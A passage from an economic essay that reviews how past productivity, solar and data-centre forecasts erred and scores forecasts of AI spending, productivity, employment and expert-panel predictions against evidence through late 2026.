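But the defence works only if forecasters had nothing except productivity data. They could also see firms spending heavily on computers and networks, and if a rule that ignores this evidence matches their forecasts, the evidence added almost nothing to them. CBO did consider it. Arnold explains in *CBO's Revised Method for Estimating and Projecting Potential TFP* that CBO thought much of the pickup was temporary because it came from faster progress in making computers, not from using them. From January 2000 CBO modelled the computer industry separately, which explained about 0.2 percentage points of the rise in total factor productivity growth from 0.8% to 1.3% a year. This serious attempt to use evidence about the technology led CBO to expect less from the boom than enthusiasts did.

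### Late again on the way down

In 2004 the typical forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters was for growth of 2.5% a year, but growth over the next decade was 1.3%. In 1995 the Congressional Budget Office had forecast 1.3%, and actual growth was much higher. Both forecasts were closer to growth in the previous decade than to growth in the next one.

CBO made a similar mistake in January 2005. By then, revisions had halved the estimated productivity pickup of the late 1990s, but growth since 2001 had been strong enough that the boom no longer looked unusual. CBO therefore dropped its special treatment of computers, which raised its forecast of total factor productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points, to 1.3% a year. CBO now dates the productivity slowdown to 2006.

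The downward revisions took years. In 2005 CBO expected the capacity of private businesses outside farming to grow by 3.43% a year between 2000 and 2015, but ten years later it put the figure at 2.45%, according to CEPR's *CBO Keeps Revising Down Potential GDP*. The difference amounts to 13% of their output by 2015. The financial crisis explains only part of this. Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* attributes about half of CBO's cuts since 2007 to trends that began before the recession. CBO had expected productivity to recover with the economy, but productivity stayed weak. The SPF forecast reached 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release.

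Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018) also found, in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, that official estimates of how much an economy can produce respond gradually to both lasting and temporary changes. An upward or downward revision to these estimates is therefore poor evidence that a change will last.

CBO's overall record looks better than this history suggests because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Its two-year growth forecasts have an average error of almost zero, but they tended to be too low in the 1980s and 1990s and too high after 2000. The typical error over five years is about 1.2 points, twelve times the 0.1 points a year that CBO now adds for AI. Private forecasters and the administration made similar errors at similar times, as one would expect if they all relied on the same faulty data, even without herding.

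### Solar power, edition after edition

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the solar projections in 13 editions of the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* with what was built. Every edition since 2002 had assumed that the solar industry would hardly grow or would even shrink, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy’s Rapid Growth?* (2017).

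In early 2016 the IEA projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, according to ScienceAlert. The world added about 75 GW that year. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) noted that the IEA's main scenario that year had yearly installations falling to 90 GW by 2035. In 2024, the world installed more than 500 GW.

The IEA raised its projections almost every year, but it accounted only for the latest level of installations and not for their growth rate. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey observes that the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data and then kept yearly installations flat again. If installations grow by 30% a year, a flat projection is too low by a factor of 1.3⁵, or 3.7, after five years. The next year's edition will be 30% higher, but its five-year projection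 will be too low by the same factor.

Noisy data can't justify this, because solar panels are easy to count and growth was fairly steady. If the noise is no larger than the changes in trend (φ = 1), the formula above gives a weight of 0.62, so a forecaster should close most of the gap within a year.

The agency replies that these were policy scenarios, not forecasts. Its main scenario showed what would follow from policies that governments had adopted or announced. Solar subsidies often have end dates, so a scenario without new policies may well show installations levelling off. This is a fair answer for the early years, when few people bought panels without a subsidy. It is less convincing for the later years, because cheap panels sell without new policies. The cost of installing solar fell by 67% from 2011, according to industry figures in Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy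 growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions*. Governments had also kept strengthening their support, so assuming that they would stop was itself a poor prediction.

The reply does not cover the IEA's separate market forecasts, which the IEA does present as forecasts. PV Tech complained in *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019) that these too had been well below actual installations. In May 2021 the IEA raised its forecast for the growth of wind and solar by 25% from six months earlier (Evans 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). The world had added 45% more renewable capacity in 2020 than in 2019, most of it wind and solar.

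### What carries over to AI

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity face the same data problem as those of the 1990s. If AI raised US productivity growth by half a percentage point from 2024 onwards, a forecaster using the learning rule would have raised the long-run forecast by only 0.5 × (1 − 0.885³), or 0.15 points, by the start of 2027. CBO's basic method may be slower still. *CBO's Economic Forecast* (Betz, 2025) describes the long-run forecast for total factor productivity as a 25-year weighted average, adjusted for anything that differs greatly from the past. If the weights were equal, the average would take more than twelve years to reflect half of a lasting change in growth. CBO's AI figure has to come from such an adjustment, so it depends on judgement about adoption. CBO added it before the data showed a gain, which forecasters did not usually do in the 1990s.

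The SPF forecast rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. The learning rule alone would produce that rise if productivity had grown by about 2.9% a year over that period, so some of it may reflect strong recent productivity growth rather than a view about AI. Strong growth also doesn't prove that AI is responsible. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* tested six measures of how exposed industries are to AI and found that none predicted where productivity accelerated up to 2024.

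Forecasts of AI's abilities, use and investment are more like those of solar power. Researchers can measure all three within months, so institutions have less reason to wait. The IEA was right that solar could not grow at the same rate forever, but it kept expecting growth to stop immediately. The closest parallel is the IMF's assumption that the AI investment boom will moderate, though the IMF has so far had to raise its forecasts for the hardware exporters only twice.

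AI is also advancing faster than either technology did, so even a correctly updated annual forecast can be badly out of date before the next edition.

Both cases are famous because forecasters were surprised, so we can't use them to estimate how often a technology disappoints. Much of the criticism of the IEA came from people who sold solar panels, such as an executive who complained in PES that the agency generally dismissed such objections. They were right about solar, though they had a financial interest in saying so, and people with something to sell also tend to favour the higher forecasts for AI. But those who thought computers had permanently raised productivity growth were wrong, even though the data seemed to support them in 2004.

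## Forecasts checked against what has happened

ChatGPT has been public for four years, long enough to check forecasts of what companies would spend on AI in a particular year. Most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity cover a decade, so early evidence can only make some look more likely than others.

### Spending on data centres

In February 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend as much as $320 billion between them that year, according to CNBC. Tom's Hardware reported that they spent about $410 billion, which is 28% more. In February 2026, *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Bloom, 2026) put the same four companies' investment at $650 billion. By October, their plans for 2026 had reached as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune. Companies control their own spending, so these overshoots mostly reflect managers deciding to spend more, but the plans were still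 too low as forecasts both times.

Projections for 2027 are moving the same way. In August, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) cited a projection that spending by the five largest investors (the same four and Oracle) would rise from $200 billion in 2024 to nearly $1 trillion by 2027. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports newer Morgan Stanley estimates that Alphabet and Amazon alone will spend $730 billion in 2027. Under the August projection, that would leave less than $270 billion for the other three, but Meta and Microsoft planned to spend up to $315 billion in 2026 without Oracle. Unless those companies cut back, the August projection was too low.

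Morgan Stanley expects a wider group of cloud companies to spend $946 billion in 2026, $1.66 trillion in 2027 and $1.77 trillion in 2028. Growth would drop from 75% in 2027 to 7% in 2028, though nobody can check the 2028 figure for two years. The predicted slowdown resembles those in the IEA's solar projections, but Morgan Stanley has better reasons to expect one, because suppliers can't quickly deliver the power and equipment that data centres need. The wait for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

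Some of the extra spending went to higher prices rather than more equipment, because data centre construction has made memory chips, storage and circuit boards more expensive. US consumer prices for a category that includes computers and software rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year for three years. A spending forecast can therefore fall further short than a forecast of computing capacity made at the same time.

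A forecaster who predicted AI spending perfectly could still have overestimated growth. Federal Reserve staff estimate that about half the money goes on imports. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the buildout through the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of higher share prices. The Minneapolis Fed notes that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, partly because housing investment has fallen.

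### Electricity for data centres

In January 2024 the IEA estimated that data centres and cryptocurrencies had used about 460 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2022. It expected them to use about 800 TWh in 2026, with a range from 620 to 1,050. In April 2025 it estimated that data centres, excluding cryptocurrencies, had used 415 TWh in 2024, and projected about 945 TWh for 2030.

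The two editions can be compared only roughly because their scope differs. Steady growth from 415 to 945 TWh over six years would reach about 546 TWh in 2026. Adding the 160 TWh that the 2024 edition expected cryptocurrencies to use gives roughly 700 TWh. The earlier central forecast was therefore probably about 14% too high, though 700 TWh is well within the range that edition gave. This check compares one IEA estimate with another, because few operators publish their consumption and even the figures for past years are estimates.

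The IEA, which underestimated solar power for years, seems to have overestimated data centres' electricity use, at least in its first forecast. Electricity use could fall short of forecasts even while spending exceeds them, because a data centre under construction costs money but uses little power until it opens, and higher chip prices raise spending without raising electricity use. The IEA's 2030 projection may still prove too low if companies open all the data centres they are now paying for.

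### Productivity so far

Productivity growth has picked up in the United States and Britain, but the official forecasters who have studied the pickup attribute little of it to AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on US productivity so far. They think the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect AI to bring large and lasting gains eventually. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it provides little evidence about models released since.

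The evidence on AI use helps explain why the effect is small. In the Census Bureau's survey, still only about one in five US firms uses AI, but other surveys, which word the question and weight firms differently, put the share between 58% and 78%. More than 40% of workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it every day. Firms also use it relatively little in research and development, where the gains could be most lasting.

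Output per hour is a poor measure of new technology over short periods because it also rises when people are busier. Suppose warehouse staff spend two hours of an eight-hour shift waiting for lorries. If orders pick up and the wait falls to one hour, each worker moves 17% more boxes with the same equipment. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publish a total factor productivity series that tries to remove this effect by subtracting changes in how intensively firms use workers and machines.

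The San Francisco economists leave open whether the recent productivity gains are lasting benefits of AI or a temporary boost from new equipment and more intensive use (Li 2026, *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*). The US economy grew by 2.1% in the year to mid-2026, about its normal rate, so faster productivity growth has come with slower growth in hours worked rather than unusually fast growth in output. Firms using AI instead of hiring would produce this pattern, but so would lower immigration, which The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* lists among the other causes.

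The Bank of England has the most direct evidence because it regularly surveys firms. In its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), those firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, which the Bank converts to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024. It attributes much of the rest of the pickup in productivity growth to firms that kept spare staff in 2022 and 2023, when hiring was difficult, and have since stopped doing so.

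Higher minimum wages and payroll taxes may also have contributed, by eliminating less productive jobs. If nine workers each produce £50 an hour and a tenth produces £20, the average is £47. If the tenth job disappears, the average rises to £50, although the other nine workers produce no more than before.

Differences between industries support the Bank's caution. Productivity has picked up in shops, hotels and restaurants, which have little exposure to AI. It has also picked up in information and communication, but not beyond the rates common before the pandemic. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* similarly finds that industries with low exposure contributed most to British productivity growth over the past year, while highly exposed ones added around 0.2 percentage points. McKinsey concludes that AI is unlikely to explain the improvement, which runs against its commercial interest.

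### What half a percent implies

How the firms' estimate compares with the ten-year forecasts depends on how quickly the gains build up. If they arrive evenly, 0.5% in three years becomes 1.7% in ten, or 0.17 percentage points a year. If each year's gain is larger than the last by the same amount, the first three years contain only 6/55 of the total, and the decade's gain is 4.6%, or an average of 0.46 points a year.

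The same observation therefore fits both CBO's order of magnitude and the median of published estimates, but it fits Acemoglu's 0.71% less well. His figure for total factor productivity corresponds to about 1.1% in labour productivity, so firms would already have achieved almost half of his maximum for the decade. The Bank reports that surveys in other countries found similar effects, which makes the comparison with his American forecast reasonable.

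Managers may overstate the gains, however. In a survey of executives at US firms, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*) found that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Workers' estimates seem even higher than managers'. The hours that euro area workers say they save would be worth about 2% of output, four times the gain British managers report. Workers may well save the time but spend it on something that doesn't increase sales.

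The British firms expect AI to add about 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three years, more than five times the rate of the last three. Large employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys got only about a third of the automation they had expected by 2022. If the British firms' forecast falls short by the same proportion, AI would add about 0.3 points a year, still about double the current rate.

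National statistics can't yet show whether the forecasts are right, because the errors in them are larger than the effect of AI. In September 2026 Britain's statistics office changed how it measures hours worked, which raised its estimate of growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2024 from about 0.5% a year to nearly 1%. That revision is as large as the median forecast of AI's annual effect. *Is AI observable in the UK productivity statistics?* (Aubrey, 2026) shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of labour data. Productivity growth since 2019 was 2.5% by the end of 2025 and 3.5% one quarter later according to the older survey, but 5.5% according to a measure that uses tax records.

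### Economists who already see a gain

Aubrey nevertheless thinks AI's effects are starting to show in the British figures as data centres open. Other economists have made stronger claims about the United States. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms had begun to benefit from earlier investments. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual tasks were not yet visible in national data, but a large upward revision to the data persuaded Imas in March 2026 that they had started to appear.

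Imas changed a published view in response to new evidence, but that evidence was a revision to official data of the kind that misled forecasters in the 1990s and early 2000s. Furman also sees signs of a small increase in supply but calls them "debatable and not large".

Industry data offer better evidence than national totals, because AI should help some industries much more than others. *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten, 2026) finds some indication that AI is contributing to growth in Britain, though it can explain only a small fraction of the pickup in the United States.

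However, the information sector is an awkward test because it contains many of the companies that sell AI, and their sales per worker can rise sharply while their customers gain nothing. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The Bank of England attributes just under a fifth of British GDP growth in 2026 to new AI activity, and thinks this growth came from developing and installing AI, not from gains elsewhere. Fast growth in an industry that only buys AI, such as insurance or law, would be stronger evidence for the optimists.

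Studies of individual firms come closer to that. Allas's *AI and productivity* cites a finding that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. If a fifth of firms, all of average size, had each gained 4%, the economy would have gained 0.8%, not far from what British managers report. But American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. At that share, the gain would be 2.8%, which nobody has found. Most firms that report using AI are probably not using it in the way that produced the 4% gain.

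### The J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 why productivity figures might understate progress at first. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to train its staff, redesign jobs and build new systems. This work resembles investment, but statisticians don't count most of it as output. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms do the work and rises once it produces results, tracing a J shape on a graph.

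A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. For two years, five of them stop production work to reorganise the firm around AI. The five then return to production, and all 100 work 10% faster.

| Year | Workers in production | Workers reorganising | Output | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 0.95 |
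| 4 | 100 | 0 | 110 | 1.10 |

Measured productivity drops by 5% in year 2 and rises by 16% in year 4, although the technology makes people only 10% faster. An economist who looked only at year 2 would be too pessimistic about AI, and one who looked only at year 4 would be too optimistic.

For a whole economy, the distortion is approximately

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − n × (growth of reorganisation spending) + u × (growth of the systems it has built up)

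where n is the uncounted spending as a share of output, and u is the income that the accumulated systems and skills earn, also as a share of output. Suppose n is 1% and spending grows by 50% a year, while u is 0.5% and the systems grow by 40%. Measured growth is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 percentage points too low. When spending stops growing, the negative term disappears and measured growth becomes too high. The J-curve therefore excuses weak productivity only while firms are rapidly increasing their spending on reorganisation.

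There is some evidence for the dip. AllMind's *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over the Next Decade* reports findings by the economist Kristina McElheran that productivity temporarily falls by 1% to 2% at firms that adopt AI heavily, before sales, employment and productivity improve. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* also expects an adjustment period that may slow measured productivity.

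But the dip is probably too small to hide a boom. If heavy adopters produce a tenth of output, a fall of 1% to 2% in their productivity lowers national productivity once, by 0.1% to 0.2%. That could offset a year or two of the gain CBO expects, but not a gain of 1.5 points a year.

Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest has begun is also hard to reconcile with how little firms have changed. In the British government's assessment, only about one in five firms use or plan to use AI, and fewer than a third of employees in the adopting firms use it. Most firms haven't started to reorganise, so they can't already be benefiting from having done so. The claim could be true of software companies, which began early.

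The J-curve explanation risks fitting any result, since weak productivity can be taken to show that firms are investing and strong productivity that the investment has paid off. One test that could refute it is to compare firms that reorganised heavily around AI by 2026 with similar firms that did not, allowing for earlier differences between them. If the heavy adopters have stopped increasing their spending on reorganisation and are still no more productive than the others by about 2030, the explanation will have failed for them. Refuting it with national productivity figures would take much longer, because economists can always say that the average firm is still near the bottom of the curve.

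### Jobs

AI's clearest effect on employment is on young people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. An earlier estimate, which Carollo and colleagues cite, was 16%. Firms have mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed people, perhaps because beginners do more of the simple, standard tasks that AI does well.

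A 19% gap in a small group can go unnoticed in total employment. If these young workers made up 3% of all employment, the shortfall would be about 0.6% of jobs, and older workers might have filled some of those. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, and firms in the Bank of England's survey report almost no effect on employment so far.

The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October 2026. Permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November. Young Canadians were also being hired less in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains part of the apparent AI effect. This is a reason to distrust any figure that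 doesn't compare exposed jobs with others, but it doesn't refute the American finding, which makes that comparison.

Aldasoro and colleagues find wider effects. Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, employment grew by about 0.8 percentage points less in the US industries most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. However, they measure exposure by the share of an industry's employees who are data scientists, so the result may partly reflect technology companies shrinking after their pandemic hiring boom. They also find that unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in countries that were well prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others, but the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

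This evidence isn't enough to score the long-range job forecasts. Employers' latest forecast of jobs displaced by AI is for 2032, and Goldman Sachs's estimate for US employment has no date. Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast ends in 2033, but it is about what computers could do, so the number of jobs lost by then won't test it.

### Which forecasts ran high and which ran low

| Forecast | Evidence by late 2026 | Judgement |
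|---|---|---|
| Four companies' spending in 2025: up to $320 billion | about $410 billion | too low |
| The same companies' spending in 2026: $650 billion | plans of up to $740 billion | almost certainly too low |
| IMF, April 2026: growth of the main AI hardware exporters in early 2026 | 4.4 points faster than forecast | too low |
| IEA, 2024: 800 TWh for data centres and cryptocurrencies in 2026 | about 700 TWh, from its 2025 edition | probably too high |
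| World Economic Forum, 2018: machines do over half of work by 2025 | about 37%, with shared work split equally | probably too high |
| Acemoglu, 2024: at most 0.71% TFP over ten years | firms' reports imply almost half already | probably too low; outcome due in 2034 |
| CBO, 2026: 0.1 points a year to 2036 | British firms report 0.1 to 0.2 | too early |
| British firms, 2026: 0.9 points a year for three years | 0.1 to 0.2 so far | due in late 2029 |
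| Goldman Sachs, 2023: 1.5 points a year after wide adoption | adoption still shallow | impossible without a start date |

Forecasts were too low where a few rich companies could decide the outcome by spending more. The clearest example of a forecast that was too high is the World Economic Forum's, which depended on thousands of ordinary firms changing how they work. Goldman Sachs's productivity forecast depends on the same change, so the Forum's record is a better guide to it than the record of spending forecasts. Acemoglu's is the exception among the productivity forecasts because it assumes so little adoption that even shallow use of AI may be enough to exceed it.

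## Panels of economists and trained forecasters

Most institutional forecasts of AI's effects run into the 2030s and come without probabilities, so nobody can score them soon. Some researchers instead ask many individuals the same precise questions and record how sure each one is. The answers show what economists personally expect of AI, and repeated surveys can show whether their views change as the technology improves.

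### Who answered, and what they imagined

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 highly accurate forecasters known as superforecasters, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence research agency's tournament on forecasting world events.

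The questions took about eight hours to answer, and only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts (3%) finished. Only two of the 69 economists who took part came from the list of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the five top journals, though *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, calls them "leading". They were also younger and more often European than the people invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers for experience and continent, which changed the results little, but no weighting can show whether people willing to spend a day on AI forecasts think differently from those who declined.

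Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Average economist's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student; do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can | 47% |
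| Rapid | surpass people at most mental and physical work; compress years of research into months or days | 14% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not firms use it, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. Superforecasters were more sceptical than economists, giving slow progress a 45% probability. AI specialists gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% probability, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

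AI may already have reached the programming ability described in the slow scenario, given the 27-hour time horizon that METR measured in November 2026. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, and the scenario also includes robots that unload dishwashers in some homes. Still, an economist answering today would probably give the slow scenario a probability below 39%.

### Growth forecasts close to the past

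The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth, first with everything considered and then assuming rapid progress.

| Group | 2025–29 | 2045–49 | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

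Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Eight of the nine medium-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%.

If AI progress is slow, the median economist expects growth of 2.0% up to 2029, the same as the typical official forecast. For moderate progress the figure is 2.6%. Weighting the three scenarios by their probabilities gives

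0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 = 2.5

On this reading, official forecasters are predicting growth for a world where AI improves slowly, and the average economist gives that outcome less than a 50% chance.

But the panel's extra half point may be partly an error. The panel's median forecast is for labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year, so GDP growth of 2.5% needs hours worked to grow by 0.5%. The median forecast is also for the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 61.0% by 2030, which by itself shrinks the workforce by 0.5% a year. To offset that and still raise hours by 0.5%, the adult population would have to grow by about 1% a year, which is unlikely while immigration is low. Medians of separate questions can be inconsistent because a different economist can be the median on each one. A budget office that runs one model of the whole economy would catch the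 inconsistency.

Even with rapid progress, the forecast changes have precedents. Annual growth of 3.5% would be about as fast as in the 1990s, though it would leave the economy 25% larger in 2050 than under the median forecast. The share of adults in the labour force would fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI. No group's median forecast came near the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI discuss.

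The economists' main reason was that new technologies spread slowly. Several pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others cited ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants stayed too close to the historical figures displayed prominently beside each question.

Adoption is the first of these reasons that anyone can check. The median economist expected generative AI to assist 10% of working hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024. Todd (2026) estimates in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted 5.7% of work by the end of 2025. If the two measures match, about a third of the expected rise came in the first year or so.

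### What the economists disagree about

Cunningham had argued that forecasters agree on the economics and differ over how good AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the spread in the economists' forecasts came from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about the economy. Two economists who disagree only about AI might both expect growth of 2.3% without rapid AI progress and 3.3% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other 25%. Their forecasts would be 2.35% and 2.55%. Two who disagree only about the economy might both give rapid progress a 15% chance and expect 2.3% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 7%. Their forecasts would be about 2.4% and 3.0%.

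For growth in 2025–29, disagreement about the economy accounts for 16.1% of the total variance and disagreement about AI for 0.3%. The rest is each economist's own uncertainty, with 78.7% of the total coming from uncertainty about what growth would be in a given scenario and 4.9% from uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

The 0.3% share for disagreement about AI is too low. Karger and colleagues had full probability ranges only for the rapid scenario and the overall forecast, so they merged slow and moderate progress into one category. This counts disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about the economy. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. If those answers follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 32 points. Multiplying that by the 0.6-point gap between the slow and moderate growth forecasts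 gives a spread of about 0.2 points, or close to 2% of the total variance. Counting this as disagreement about AI leaves about 14% for the economy and 2% for AI, a ratio of seven to one instead of fifty to one.

Participants may also have interpreted the same label differently. Karger and colleagues concede this but think the effect is small, because the written answers mostly departed from the scenarios in the same way, with faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. Cunningham could still be right about the public debate, which includes people in the AI industry with far more extreme expectations than anyone in the sample.

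### Why an institution might hardly move

The finding gives institutions whose growth forecasts barely changed a better defence than they have offered. Take an economist who becomes much more confident about AI and moves from the average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14% to 10%, 60% and 30%. With the same growth forecast for each scenario, the overall figure goes from 2.5% to

0.10 × 2.0 + 0.60 × 2.6 + 0.30 × 3.3 = 2.75

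Doubling the odds of rapid AI progress and nearly ruling out slow progress adds a quarter of a percentage point to growth, and about a third of a point in 2045–49. An institution that shares the median economist's view of the economy should therefore make small revisions even after major news about AI.

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, answered a shorter version of the main survey's questions. Its median economist put the probability of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but both groups' median growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5%. The median 90th percentile forecast was higher in LEAP, at 5.0% compared with 4.0%. The two groups were different economists, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

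The defence depends on how much growth very capable AI would bring, the question on which economists disagree most and have the least evidence. Evidence about what happens inside firms that use AI heavily could settle that question, but new benchmark results can't, so an institution with a steady forecast should be able to say what evidence from firms would make it change. None of the institutions has published growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress with a probability for each, as the panel did.

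### How well panels forecast AI

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament where 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about dangers to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The LEAP forecasts are from the panel's experts.

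| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | gold-level score in July 2025 |
| Specialists, 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | the same |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | hydrogen from renewable power at $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 | $7.50 |
| Newsletter readers, for 2025 | 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40.7% |
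| Newsletter readers, for 2025 | 62% on a test of hacking skills | 82% |
| Newsletter readers, for 2025 | $16 billion in yearly revenue for three AI companies | $30.4 billion |
| LEAP, late 2025 | 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

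The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. According to a comment beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them. But nearly all the forecasters' errors on AI underestimated progress. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because the 2022 forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

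Superforecasters did worst on AI. On four benchmark questions, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. Their skill comes from questions about world events, where the safest guess is often that little will change. The newsletter readers, who had weaker credentials but followed AI closely, were mostly close on benchmarks. They too underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure.

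Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median was much more accurate than its members but still didn't clearly beat the formula. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, gives one reason. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often set forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Benchmark scores are much less noisy than the productivity data of the 1990s, so there was less reason to hedge this way.

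The errors are largest for the hardest achievements. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

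### When economists expected too much

Economists overestimated how much AI would speed up programmers in a 2025 METR trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Economists who knew the design but not the results predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

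In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true saving is larger because some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The economists were probably right about the direction of the effect a year later, but the trial does not support their forecast of a 39% saving for this kind of work.

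The economists' figure would have been a good guess for Merali's experiment, in which participants took 45% less time on short tasks without a long history. They seem to have assumed that experts working on large projects they already understood would save a similar share of their time. Growth models make the same kind of assumption when they apply one saving per task to a whole economy.

This makes it risky to raise a panel's growth forecast just because the panel underestimated AI. The same kind of people have underestimated what AI can do but, in this trial, overestimated how much it helps.

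### Asking the same people again

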